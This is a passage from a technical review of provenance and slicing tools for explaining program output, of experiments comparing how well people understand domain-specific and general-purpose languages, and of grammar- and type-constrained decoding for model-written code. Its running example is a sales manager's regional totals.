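Either of North's two sales, combined with m1, is enough to derive Ana's row. We can answer different questions by giving the labels different values. Setting every label to 1 gives the number of ways to derive the row, which is 2. Changing o1 to 0 leaves one way, so Ana would stay on the list if that sale were fictitious. For why-provenance, *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) defines addition as collecting the witnesses from both sides, and multiplication as merging each witness on the left with each one on the right. Here that produces {{m1, o1}, {m1, o2}}.

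Totals need an extension, because orders that go into a sum aren't alternatives. If the manager's program accepted orders of exactly 1000, either o1 or o2 would be enough for North to appear, but it would take both to reach 2200. The extended method attaches each label to the amount it contributed:

$$o_1\otimes 1200+o_2\otimes 1000$$

For the program as written, the expression is just o1 ⊗ 1200.

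These explanations depend on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries can return the same rows on every database but have different why-provenance, for example because one contains a redundant join. If two models write different SQL for the same task, an auditor could therefore get different explanations for identical answers. The *minimal* witnesses, those that contain no smaller witness, are the same for equivalent queries.

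### The order that is missing

The manager might next ask why the total leaves out the order of exactly 1000. The dynamic slice is little help. It contains line 6 because that test let o1 through, but when the same test rejected o2, nothing happened that could affect a later value. In the semiring calculation, o2 passes the test for sales and fails the test for size, so its label becomes o2 · 1 · 0 = 0 and drops out of the sum. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) notes that researchers had mostly confined the semiring approach to queries without negation, which is a related limitation.

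To explain an absence, a tool has to take the missing row and evaluate the filter on it:

| Condition | With the values from o2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `kind = 'sale'` | `'sale' = 'sale'` | True |
| `amount > 1000` | `1000 > 1000` | False |
| Both conditions | `true AND false` | False |

The order is missing from the total because its amount is 1000 and the condition requires an amount greater than 1000. Changing the amount to 1001 or changing `>` to `>=` would include it. The run gives no reason to prefer one change over the other.

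*I-Rex* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an SQL debugger that displays filters in this way. A user can select a row of the answer to see the input rows behind it and how much each one contributed to a sum, or select input rows and see how the conditions evaluate on them. In the paper's example, a query estimates what customers spend at each bar, and the total for a bar called Edge looks too high. The user traces the total back and finds that it includes 16 dollars from Ben buying a beer that Ben doesn't like, because the query checked only that Ben likes some beer, not this one.

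I-Rex follows the query as its author wrote it, but the database may run a very different plan because its optimiser rearranges queries for speed. The explanation accurately reflects what the query means, which is what someone looking for a mistake in the query needs, but not how the database ran it.

Hu and colleagues tested I-Rex in a university database course, on two problems with two and three bugs.

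| Problem | Students | Mean time | Mean bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with I-Rex | 38 | 12.9 minutes | 1.13 of 2 |
| First, without | 102 | 20.6 minutes | 1.18 of 2 |
| Second, with I-Rex | 37 | 19.1 minutes | 1.91 of 3 |
| Second, without | 103 | 27.6 minutes | 1.85 of 3 |

Students who used the tool were faster but found about as many bugs as those who didn't. Because students chose whether to use it, some of the difference in speed may come from the kind of student who tries a new tool rather than from the tool itself.

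### Functional programs that explain their work

Slicing was first developed for programs that change variables step by step. *Functional Programs that Explain their Work* (Perera, Acar and colleagues, 2012) presents a version for functional programs, which compute new values instead of changing old ones. This version lets the user ask about any part of a result.

1. The tool runs the program and records a trace of every evaluation step.
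2. The user replaces the uninteresting parts of the result with *holes*, written □. To ask about the second element of the list 7, 8, 3, the user would enter □, 8, □.
3. The tool pushes this partial result backwards through the trace and discards whatever it didn't need. Perera and colleagues call this *unevaluation*.
4. It assembles what is left into a copy of the program and its input, with holes for everything it discarded.

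If the program made that list by adding one to each element of 6, 7, 2, the copy keeps the 7 and the instruction to add one, but has holes for the 6 and the 2. Running the copy still produces the 8. Perera and colleagues proved that there is always a smallest copy that does this, and that unevaluation finds it:

$$\text{uneval}(v)\sqsubseteq p'\iff v\sqsubseteq \text{eval}(p')$$

Here *v* is the partial result, *p′* is any copy of the program with holes in it, and ⊑ means "has at least as many holes as, and otherwise agrees with". A copy is enough to produce *v* exactly when it includes everything in uneval(*v*). This doesn't contradict Weiser's proof, because the guarantee applies to one finished run under a precise rule for evaluating holes.

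Suppose a functional version of the manager's program calculates only North's total, testing each order's region first, then its kind, then its amount. The smallest sufficient input for the result 1200 is:

| Order | Region | Kind | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | North | sale | 1200 |
| o2 | North | sale | 1000 |
| o3 | North | refund | □ |
| o4 | South | □ | □ |
| o5 | South | □ | □ |

Unlike the why-provenance, the slice includes the order for 1000. If that amount were a hole, the program couldn't determine whether to count the order, so it couldn't compute a total. The refund's amount is a hole because the program had already excluded o3 for being a refund.

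Even the smallest slice can be useless if the program runs the same lines many times. Perera and colleagues give the example of a faulty merge sort that turns 1, 2, 3 into 1, 3, 3. The slice for the wrong 3 in the middle doesn't help find the bug, because the run needed every part of the sorting code at some point. They therefore also slice the trace, which keeps repeated uses of a line separate. The trace slice highlights the step in the faulty branch that put the 3 there. *Imperative Functional Programs that Explain their Work* (2017) extends the method to programs that change stored values, for which the tool must also track the relevant parts of memory backwards.

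### Asking why something did or did not happen

All these methods require the user to ask a precise question. Amy Ko and Brad Myers made this easier with the Whyline, a debugger in which the user clicks on something in the program's output and picks a question from a menu. They first built it for Alice, a programming environment for making animations (Ko and Myers, 2004). In user tests, it cut debugging time by a factor of almost eight and helped people complete 40% more tasks. The Java version (Ko and Myers, 2008) finds answers using static and dynamic slicing and an analysis of which methods can call which. On one task, novices using it were twice as fast as experts without it.

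One test program let people draw in colours they mixed with sliders, but the colours came out wrong. People without the Whyline took a median of 10 minutes to find the cause, mostly by searching the code for the word "color". With the Whyline, a user can click on a line in the drawing and ask why it has that colour. A follow-up question leads to the code that created the colour, where the program reads the green slider instead of the blue one.

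To answer a "why didn't" question, the tool finds the code that would have produced the missing output and then looks for the reason it didn't run, such as a condition that was false. In the manager's program, that code is line 10 and the condition is on line 6.

In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, Ko and Myers tested the tool on ArgoUML, a 150,000-line design program. They gave 20 master's students in software engineering two real bug reports, with 30 minutes for each. Half of the students used the Whyline, and the other half used an ordinary debugger built into the same interface so that only the debugging features differed.

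| Task | Solved with the Whyline | Solved with the ordinary debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that does nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Find out why a list omits a class | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Whyline users also finished the first task in about half the time. Participants in both groups were new to the code and could not edit it, which ruled out a common debugging technique. Their situation was therefore less typical of professional programmers, but fairly similar to that of someone who has just received a large program from a model.

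Participants hardly used the "why didn't" questions (the median was zero on both tasks), even though the second task was about something missing. Those who tried them were often frustrated by the wait, which could approach a minute because the tool had to search every path that might have led to the missing output. The study is therefore good evidence for tracing what happened, but it tells us very little about explaining why something didn't happen.

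### Restricted languages and general-purpose code

In the manager's pipeline language, a program can only pass a table from one step to the next, so a tool can find every dependence by looking at the steps. The explanation of North's total is one order and two filters. *Language-integrated Provenance* (Fehrenbach and Cheney, 2016) added why- and where-provenance of this kind to an existing language, Links, by rewriting its database queries, without needing to change the database.

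Fluid, a small language for interactive documents, applies the same idea to charts and text. *Literate Execution* (Bond, Pake and colleagues, 2026) describes how each run builds a graph of which values depend on which others. In its example, a reader points at a segment of a bar chart about British climate policy and sees the government actions counted in that segment. Fluid looks rather like Python, but it keeps the graph simple by having no classes, no global state and no reassignment of variables.

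Exact explanations can be long. If a total covers a million orders, its provenance has a million terms. I-Rex has to show such results a page at a time.

General-purpose languages allow programs in which dependences are hard to see. Someone could add these two lines above the manager's loop:

```python
backup = orders
backup[1]["amount"] = 1001
```

North's total is now 2201, though neither line mentions totals and the second doesn't mention `orders`. This is *aliasing*, where two names refer to the same data. A static slicer has to work out which names might share data, and it must keep a line if it can't rule that out. *Side effects* cause a similar problem, because a function that appears only to format a date may also change an order. With *reflection*, a program uses text that it builds or reads while running to choose which function to call, so the function's name may not be in the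 source.

If a program calls outside code that the slicer can't see, Weiser's method has to assume that the code reads and changes every variable it can reach. The slice can then grow to include much of the program.

Dynamic methods avoid some of this guesswork because they observe which data each name refers to and which function the program calls as it runs. But they have to record a great deal. The Java Whyline works from recordings because analysing a live program was too slow, and for code that it didn't record, it can show only that a call took place.

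The difference depends on which features of its language a program uses. A Python function that only filters and adds is nearly as easy to trace as the pipeline.

### Slices and provenance for model-written code

Recent systems mostly use execution records to help a model repair code, not to explain the code to a person. *CausalRepair* (2026) slices the failing test statically and the program dynamically, so the repairing model gets only code related to the failure. *InspectCoder* (2025) has a model fix generated programs by examining them in a real debugger, because models can predict a run incorrectly, and the incorrect trace can make their repairs worse.

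Another system, also named TraceCoder but unrelated to the one that keeps a history of repairs, has a model insert `print` statements into faulty code and then runs the code. The model is instructed not to change the program's logic, but nothing else prevents it from doing so, which makes the trace less trustworthy than one from an ordinary debugger. All three systems start from code that fails a test. If the manager's only test expects 1200 for North, the code passes and these systems have no failure to start from.

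Provenance can expose a mistake in code that passes an automatic check. In *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to replace numbers in scientific text with Fluid expressions that compute them from the paper's data. It succeeded in 74.9% of cases when the prompt included the number and in 57.1% when it didn't. One expression was supposed to look up the running time of a model called LSTM but used the row for LSTM2. The output matched the text, so the automatic check accepted it. The researchers noticed the mistake only when they changed the data and the expression gave the wrong answer. Since Fluid highlights the data behind each number, an author who pointed at this one could also have seen that it came from the wrong row.

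*Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations* (2024) uses why-provenance as evidence when explaining a SQL query translated from a question in ordinary language.

### Exact explanations of unwanted results

The manager's request allowed three readings, and provenance explains North's total equally well under each of them.

| Reading of the request | North | Provenance of the total |
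|---|---|---|
| Strictly over 1000, refunds dropped | 1200 | o1 ⊗ 1200 |
| At least 1000, refunds dropped | 2200 | o1 ⊗ 1200 + o2 ⊗ 1000 |
| Strictly over 1000, refunds subtracted | −300 | o1 ⊗ 1200 + o3 ⊗ (−1500) |

Every expression in the last column faithfully explains its total, but at most one of the totals is what the manager wanted. Slices and traces have the same limit, because they explain a result relative to the program that produced it. Ko and Myers found that the Whyline helped people find the faulty method but often didn't help them understand what was wrong with it, since the tool has "no special knowledge of the program's intended behavior".

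An exact explanation can still help someone who knows the intent. In the bar example, the user knew that the query was supposed to check whether Ben likes that beer, so they could recognise the 16 dollars as a mistake. In *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026) tried to make such errors easier to notice in SQL written by models. They argue that running a query can't establish whether it answers the question, because subtle errors may not show up in the data at hand. Their tool, DecoVal, splits the query into smaller queries that together are equivalent to the original, and pairs each with its own question.

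In a test with 20 students who knew SQL, each student judged one query whole and another in pieces with DecoVal. They caught 36% of the errors in the whole queries and 91% with DecoVal, and they rejected no correct queries. Each percentage comes from at most 20 judgments, but the difference is large. Three language models also caught 7 to 17 percentage points more of the errors when they checked queries in pieces.

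For the manager's query, one piece could be the filter `amount > 1000`, shown beside the question "Which orders are large?" The manager would then see the model's definition of "large" and have to decide whether an order of exactly 1000 counts.

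## Whether people understand domain-specific programs more accurately

If the sales manager has to approve the regional totals, the pipeline seems the safer version to show them, because each line resembles part of the request. The InfoQ article makes this argument for tax consultants and clinicians but doesn't test it. Researchers have tested a related claim by asking people questions about equivalent programs in a DSL and a general-purpose language. In most of these experiments, people did better with the DSL. But the experiments mainly measure whether people can tell what a program does, and the manager needs to notice when it does the wrong thing.

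### The first comparisons

*Comparing General-Purpose and Domain-Specific Languages* (Kosar, Oliveira and colleagues, 2010) examines XAML, a DSL for describing a program's windows and buttons, and C# Forms, a library for building them in the general-purpose language C#. The researchers analysed answers from 35 second-year computer science students, who took more than three hours on average to answer 44 questions. The students rated their own knowledge of C# Forms at a median of 4 out of 5 and of XAML at 1 out of 5, so they had a short tutorial on each before starting.

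| Type of question | Correct with XAML | Correct with C# Forms |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the notation | 57.6% | 41.0% |
| Understanding a given program | 64.6% | 50.9% |
| Changing a program | 71.0% | 33.3% |
| All questions | 64.3% | 43.4% |

XAML's advantage was largest for changing programs, but an auditor mostly reads them. When students had to choose the correct result of a given program, 77% of answers were right with XAML and 70% with C# Forms. In the question closest to an audit, students had to find statements that were grammatically valid but made no sense, and 39% of answers were right with C# Forms and 35% with XAML. Kosar and colleagues attribute the better C# Forms result to the students' experience with C#. The difference is too small to show that C# is better for this task, but XAML did not visibly help.

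The study also tries to explain XAML's advantage, using a list of "cognitive dimensions" such as how closely a notation matches the problem and how easily it leads to careless mistakes. The researchers decided which dimensions were relevant to each question and gave each dimension a score:

$$D_i=\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{Q_{ij}\,S_j}{C_j}$$

*Q<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if dimension *i* is relevant to question *j* and 0 otherwise, *S<sub>j</sub>* is the success rate on that question, and *C<sub>j</sub>* is the number of dimensions relevant to it. The formula divides the credit for each question equally among its relevant dimensions. The researchers marked three dimensions as relevant to all 11 kinds of question, so those three have the same scores, 1.127 for XAML and 0.749 for C# Forms. The calculation can't distinguish between them, and it would give XAML higher scores whatever the reason for the students'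 success.

Kosar, Mernik and Carver (2012), in *Program comprehension of domain-specific and general-purpose languages*, report three related experiments, on user interfaces, diagrams of product features, and drawings of graphs. The alternative to the DSL was a Java library for the feature diagrams and a C library for the graphs. People were more accurate and more efficient with the DSLs.

Participants in those experiments worked on paper. In 2018, Kosar and other colleagues repeated them with development environments, the editors that programmers normally use, and gave each participant only one kind of language. Participants again understood the DSL programs better. Wilson's review *Program Comprehension of Domain-Specific and General-Purpose Languages* (2021) concludes that people who doubt the benefits of DSLs now have to prove their case. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one research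 group's work on three domains.

### Rebuilding a data pipeline

A more recent experiment used programs much like the manager's. In *Can a domain-specific language improve program structure comprehension of data pipelines?*, Heltweg, Schwarz and Riehle (2025) compared Python and its pandas library with Jayvee, a DSL for data pipelines. A Jayvee program to load the company's orders into a database would look roughly like this, with the settings left out:

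```
pipeline OrdersPipeline {
  OrdersExtractor
    -> OrdersInterpreter
    -> OrdersLoader;

  block OrdersExtractor oftype CSVExtractor { ... }
  block OrdersInterpreter oftype TableInterpreter { ... }
  block OrdersLoader oftype SQLiteLoader { ... }
}
```

The lines with arrows give the order of the steps, and each block below them defines one step.

The 57 participants were volunteers from a master's course on data engineering. Each read one pipeline in Jayvee and a different one in Python, and chance decided which language came first. This is called a crossover design, and it lets researchers compare each person's results in one language with the same person's results in the other. Each task had four steps:

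1. The participant read a list of possible pipeline steps, such as downloading a file, while the code was hidden.
2. They revealed the code, which started a timer.
3. They picked out the steps that the pipeline contained and dragged them into order.
4. They submitted the answer, which stopped the timer.

An answer was correct only if it had all the right steps, no others, and the right order.

| | Correct with Python | Wrong with Python |
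|---|---|---|
| Correct with Jayvee | 17 people | 24 people |
| Wrong with Jayvee | 5 people | 11 people |

People were nearly twice as likely to be right with Jayvee (41 people, 72%) as with Python (22 people, 39%). The study reports an odds ratio of 4.8, but this does not mean that people were 4.8 times as likely to be right with Jayvee. The ratio uses only the people who got one task right and the other wrong, and divides the 24 who were right only with Jayvee by the 5 who were right only with Python.

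Participants took a median of 252 seconds with Jayvee and 234 with Python, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .546). They also found the two languages about equally easy, with a median difficulty of 2 out of 5 for both, even though they made many more mistakes with Python. An auditor who approves a program because it seemed easy to follow could likewise have misunderstood it.

All-or-nothing scoring treats someone who missed one step the same as someone who understood nothing. The individual mistakes are more informative:

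| Mistake | Python | Jayvee |
|---|---|---|
| First pipeline: left out selecting some of the columns | 13 | 2 |
| First pipeline: left out translating the column names | 4 | 3 |
| Second pipeline: added a translation step that didn't exist | 7 | 3 |
| Second pipeline: left out adding a new column | 7 | 3 |
| Second pipeline: left out downloading the file | 4 | 0 |

Only 28 people read the first pipeline in Python, and nearly half of them missed the column selection. The code selected columns with a list of names in square brackets and converted data types in the same expression. This expression could account for more than half of the gap between the languages, and a Python programmer could have written it more clearly. Readers missed the downloads for a similar reason. The pandas function `read_csv` opens files on the internet the same way it opens files on the user's computer, while Jayvee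 has different blocks for the two.

In a survey afterwards, many participants said Jayvee's overview helped because it let them skip details they didn't need. They also liked that each block had a name and did one thing. Python programmers can divide up their code like this too, but one participant commented that "hardly anybody will do this". Another complained that in Python "every pipeline is a new pipeline". Some disliked having to jump between Jayvee's overview and its blocks, and some couldn't tell whether one type of block kept or removed its input columns. These comments suggest causes for the difference in accuracy, but the experiment didn't test those causes separately.

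The task also suited Jayvee particularly well, because participants had to list the steps in order and a Jayvee program begins with such a list. Someone could get much of the answer from the block names alone if they were accurate. The researchers wrote these programs and made sure the names were accurate, but a model can give a block a name that doesn't match what it does.

### Type rules and marine ecology

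Helpful names can't explain the result of Klanten, Hanenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Readability of Domain-Specific Languages*, because the programs in their experiment were strings of random words and numbers, such as "Couch Book 18 Couch". Participants had to work out the type of each string, meaning the kind of value it stands for, from a type rule. Programming-language researchers write these rules in a compact notation, with the conditions above a line and the conclusion below it. This is the rule for an `if` expression:

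$$\frac{\Gamma\vdash c:\text{Bool}\qquad \Gamma\vdash t_1:T\qquad \Gamma\vdash t_2:T}{\Gamma\vdash \text{if }(c)\text{ then }t_1\text{ else }t_2:T}$$

If the condition *c* is a "Bool" (true or false) and both branches have type *T*, the whole expression has type *T*. Γ stands for the types already known. A Java version of such a rule stores the type of each part in a variable and then compares the types with an `if` statement.

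Twelve undergraduates each answered 64 questions, half with the rules in this notation and half with Java. They took 35 seconds on average with the notation and 67 with Java. The difference grew with the number of parts they had to read. With two parts, they took 22 seconds with the notation and 30 with Java, and with five parts they took 53 and 129. They made 5 mistakes in 384 answers with the notation and 15 in 384 with Java. With so few mistakes, the evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on speed. Everyone also started with a block of Java questions, so practice may have slightly improved their results with the notation.

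The researchers had expected the opposite, because their students often complained that the notation was needlessly complicated. What people say about a language's readability may therefore be a poor guide to how well they read it.

None of these participants were experts in a field outside computing, the people who are supposed to benefit most from DSLs. In a 2017 study by Johanson and Hasselbring, however, marine ecologists with moderate programming experience answered questions about ecosystem simulations. Klanten and colleagues report that the 40 participants answered correctly 61% more often with a DSL for these simulations than with C++, and took 31% less time. This is the most direct support for InfoQ's argument, but C++ is hard for occasional programmers, and the gap might have been smaller with Python and a good library.

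### An experiment with no clear winner

*Model Transformation Languages under a Magnifying Glass* (Hebig, Seidl and colleagues, 2018) found much less benefit. A model is a structured description of something, such as the classes in a program, and a transformation turns one model into another. The study compared two DSLs for writing transformations, ATL and QVT-O, with Xtend, a modern general-purpose language similar to Java.

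They gave 78 graduate students one language each, which the students had learned at least a month earlier. The students solved 231 tasks on paper. To test understanding, the researchers handed out a transformation and an input, and asked for a drawing of the output. Other tasks were to change a transformation or to write a new one. One scenario converted diagrams of product features from one format to another, and the other added methods to a description of a program. These are the average scores out of 1:

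| Task | ATL | QVT-O | Xtend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand, product features | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Understand, program description | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Change, product features | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Change, program description | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Write, product features | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Write, program description | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

QVT-O did better than Xtend on five of the six tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. With only about 13 people for each language and scenario, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it doesn't show that the languages are equally good. ATL's scores for understanding, by contrast, were almost the same as Xtend's.

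The DSLs seemed to help with some skills, such as copying connected objects. But the hardest skill in any of the languages was understanding and writing conditions on values. Even the 60 students who had shown they could read the diagrams averaged only 0.32 on this skill, compared with over 0.5 on every other skill.

The manager's condition, `amount > 1000`, looks the same in Python and in the pipeline. Hebig and colleagues note that transformation languages tend to borrow their notation for such expressions from elsewhere. A DSL can make the order of the steps much clearer, but its readers still have to interpret an ordinary comparison.

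### Who took part and what they read

Nearly all of these experiments used students. Heltweg and colleagues chose theirs to stand in for people who work with data but aren't professional programmers. But at the start of the course, the students' median rating of their own programming experience was 7 out of 10, and a sales manager would probably rate theirs much lower. Someone with less experience might gain more from a DSL, or might be unable to follow either version.

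The students usually knew the general-purpose language better than the DSL. Wilson plausibly argues that experiments with people new to a DSL may underestimate its benefits. But the students had also just had lessons in the DSL. Before the Jayvee experiment, they had attended two lectures and completed an exercise. A manager who looks at a pipeline once a year would have forgotten most of what those lessons taught.

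The programs in these experiments were also small. The same task takes more code in Jayvee than in pandas, and Heltweg and colleagues expect large pipelines to take longer to read in Jayvee. The French income tax program, which only a handful of experts could audit, is far larger than any of the programs tested.

Heltweg and colleagues also largely designed Jayvee, and they acknowledge the risk of bias. They chose their hypotheses before collecting data and published their materials so that others can repeat the experiment. Hebig and colleagues had no part in developing the languages they tested, and theirs is the only study that found no clear benefit. But there are too few studies to show that researchers find larger benefits for languages they designed, and Kosar and colleagues found a large advantage for XAML, which they did not design.

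DSLs also vary in quality, and Wilson would like to see well-designed ones compared with badly designed ones. Klanten and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that comes close. Researchers added an operator to SQL that let people build queries step by step, and 24 participants wrote queries in 52% of the usual time. The experiment measured writing rather than reading, but it suggests that the choice between two DSLs can matter as much as the choice between a DSL and Python.

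### Noticing that a program is wrong

If Heltweg and colleagues had used the manager's pipeline, a participant would have earned full marks for putting the steps in order: read the orders, keep the sales, keep the large ones, total them by region. That answer would be correct whether the filter used `> 1000` or `>= 1000`, although the choice changes North's total. The participant could therefore understand the structure and still miss the mistake. Heltweg and colleagues expect Jayvee to do well on tasks such as locating errors too, but they leave those tasks to future work, and their experiment gives no direct evidence about them.

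In two small trials, people checked DSL code against a description of what it should do. Most of the law students who were ready to certify the Catala program had missed its reversed comparison. In the other trial, students caught far more of the errors in model-written SQL when DecoVal showed them each query in pieces. Neither trial included a Python or Java version, so they can't show whether a DSL makes such errors easier to find. They show that people can miss many errors in DSL code, and that the way a tool presents the code can greatly affect how many they catch.

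None of these experiments showed people a request along with a model's programs for it in both kinds of language. The user study of TiCoder, a tool that asks users to approve tests, used Python code. Anka is a DSL for models to write, but its designers haven't tested it on people.

*The Impact of Code Bloat on Genetic Program Comprehension* (2023) looks at how well people understand DSL code written by a machine, though not by a language model. The programs were attribute grammars, which define the meaning of a small language by attaching equations to its grammar rules. Some were produced by genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate programs and keeps the most successful. For most questions, students had to choose the correct grammar for a given language from several options, which is fairly close to checking a program against a request.

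With grammars written by people, students answered just under 80% of the questions correctly. With the generated grammars, another group answered about 50% correctly, even though that group had done better on an earlier test of the subject. One generated grammar calculated a robot's position correctly but swapped its horizontal and vertical coordinates while doing so. Nobody who got that version answered the question correctly. Language models learn from code that people wrote, so their programs are usually less strange than these grammars, and the size of the effect may be different for them.

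The researchers then padded the human-written grammars with useless arithmetic, such as adding 1 and subtracting it again. A new group of students answered just under 50% of the questions correctly. They rated the padded grammars about as simple as the earlier group had rated the originals.

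## What changes when a language model writes the domain-specific program

A language model can translate the manager's request into the pipeline language, so nobody has to write the pipeline by hand. Ordinary software can handle the remaining steps.

| Step | Tool | What someone can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Request to pipeline | Language model | Estimates of influence, plus whatever the session log recorded |
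| Pipeline to SQL | Compiler | The lines behind most parts of the query |
| SQL to regional totals | Database | The orders behind each total |

An InfoQ article recommends having a language model write a domain-specific program for tax calculations. The model writes the program once, and an interpreter can then run it for every citizen and show the steps behind each bill. The article rejects asking a model to calculate each citizen's tax directly, because models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic and nobody could have justified a bill by pointing to a model's weights. Two research systems, 3DGen and Astrogator, also put a small formal language between the request and the code.

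The first step is as hard to trace as it was when the model wrote Python, but it now produces only four lines. The model's reading of "large" is on one of them, which could be either of these:

```
filter amount > 1000
filter amount >= 1000
```

The sign changes North's total, but the parser accepts both lines because the grammar allows any operator between a name and a value. The compiler will translate either line and record its origin correctly. To choose the right one, someone must know the intent and notice the sign, which is easy to miss, as the Catala trial showed.

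The gain over Python is larger in a long program than in one this short. A threshold could be almost anywhere in a thousand lines of Python, while in the pipeline language every condition has to be on a line that starts with `filter`.

### Masking tokens that break the grammar

Models sometimes write programs that the parser rejects. Whoever runs the model can prevent this with *grammar-constrained decoding*. Before the software picks each token, a checker works out which tokens could still lead to a complete program in the language. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

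$$q(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p(t)}{\sum_{u\in A}p(u)} & \text{if } t\in A\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's own probability for token *t* at this step, *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *q*(*t*) is the new probability. Suppose the model has written `filter amount` and its next token has these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
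|---|---|---|
| `>` | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 |
| `>=` | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33 |
| `over` | 0.1 | 0 |

The mask removes `over`, which the language doesn't have. But `>` is still twice as likely as `>=`, because the software divides both probabilities by the same number. If the model gives the wrong reading of "large" a higher probability than the right one, masking doesn't change that.

Masking can also hide the fact that a language can't express the request. Suppose the model reads "leaving out refunds" as an instruction to subtract them, and gets this far:

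```
from orders
filter amount > 1000
group region: sum amount
```

The model would now continue with `- refunds`, but the pipeline language has no subtraction. Without a mask, the parser would reject the finished program, and someone would find out that the language can't subtract. A mask prevents the model from writing the minus sign. If the model stops there, the program runs and adds North's refund to its sale, giving 2700, which is wrong under all three readings of the request.

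Rejecting invalid programs and trying again would be safer in this case. Suppose the model starts this way in 60% of runs, and in the other 40% starts with `filter kind == "sale"` and writes a valid program. If the company discarded every program that the parser rejected, all the remaining ones would exclude refunds. With masking, the 60% become well-formed programs with wrong totals, because their first lines were valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) makes the general point that masking step by step can give different probabilities from generating whole programs and keeping the valid ones.

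Even the guarantee of well-formed output depends on the checker, which is harder to build than a parser because a token can contain half a keyword or several symbols, and the checker must handle tens of thousands of possible tokens in milliseconds. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had found fast checkers that let invalid programs through, blocked valid ones, or never finished their setup.

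Bhat and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that a checker called GreatGramma is *sound*, meaning that every token it allows can still lead to a valid program, and *complete*, meaning that it allows every such token. In the process, they found and fixed a bug in the published design that could let the output end in the middle of a word or symbol. The proof assumes that extra whitespace between words never changes a program's meaning, so it may not apply to languages such as Python, where indentation matters.

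*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that an exact mask doesn't guarantee that the generated program will finish running or do the right thing. Many companies also can't apply their own masks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, notes that such techniques need open weights and that commercial vendors have moved away from letting users control how the software picks tokens. A company that uses a commercial model can still run the parser on the finished program and send any errors back to the model.

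### Ruling out type errors

A grammar allows `filter region > 1000`, although comparing the name of a region with a number makes no sense. Preventing this takes a checker that also tracks the type of each value. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a large part of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. In the paper's tests of open models, about 94% of compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

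In one example, the model has converted some text to a number called `num` and has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` takes text. A grammar would allow `, 10)` next, which completes the call but passes it a number. The type checker searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and allows the model to write it. Across models of 2 to 34 billion parameters, this method more than halved compilation errors when models wrote or translated programs. It raised the number of programs that passed their tests by 3.5% to 5.5%.

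Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same six models in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, running each setting ten times. They found that the constraint usually made programs less likely to pass. On HumanEval, at the least random setting, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% of problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Some constrained runs hit a time or length limit, but those limits explain at most 3.5 points of the 10-point drop.

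The researchers blame the parts of TypeScript that the checker doesn't support. In one problem, a small model called a function, `isPalindrome`, before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the checker does not. With the constraint on, the model wrote `is`, could not continue with `Palindrome`, and completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but counted the wrong things.

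Biagiola and colleagues then tried TOML, a simple language for configuration files, with a checker for its whole grammar. This time the constraint improved correctness, by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they removed features from the checker, correctness fell by as much as 97%. These results favour small DSLs, whose designers can realistically write a checker for the entire language. But no type checker would catch the wrong operator in the manager's threshold, since `>` and `>=` both accept two numbers.

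### A language designed for models to write

A language designer can also try to make mistakes less likely in the first place. Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, presents a DSL for data pipelines that gives each operation only one form. Python's pandas library has at least three ways to filter a table, while Anka has one. Anka programs consist of named steps, and each operation must name its result. One of the paper's examples is close to the manager's program:

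```
STEP filter_large:
    FILTER orders WHERE amount > 1000 INTO large_orders
```

Al Mazrouei gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a roughly 100-line guide to Anka and had it write both Anka and Python. A task counted as solved if at least half of the model's attempts gave the right output.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Solved in Anka | Solved in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step pipelines | 10 | 100% | 60% |
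| Finance | 20 | 90% | 85% |
| Filtering | 10 | 96.7% | 100% |
| Aggregation, new columns and text | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| "Hard" logic with edge cases | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| "Adversarial" tasks, meant to cause errors | 20 | Not reported | Not reported |

The paper emphasises Anka's 40-point advantage on multi-step pipelines, a difference of four tasks. On the other 70 tasks with results, Python scored slightly higher, with 95.7% to Anka's 95.2%. The paper gives overall scores of 95.8% for Anka and 91.2% for Python "across 100 benchmark problems", but these are the averages for the 80 tasks in the results table. The paper doesn't explain why the table omits the 20 adversarial tasks, which were designed to provoke mistakes.

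Some of the figures also don't fit the scoring rule. With ten tasks, each either solved or not, a score has to be a multiple of 10%, which rules out 96.7%. It also rules out the 86.7% that a second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored on the multi-step tasks in Anka (it scored 60% in Python). Both figures are possible with 30 attempts, which suggests three attempts per task instead of the ten the paper describes.

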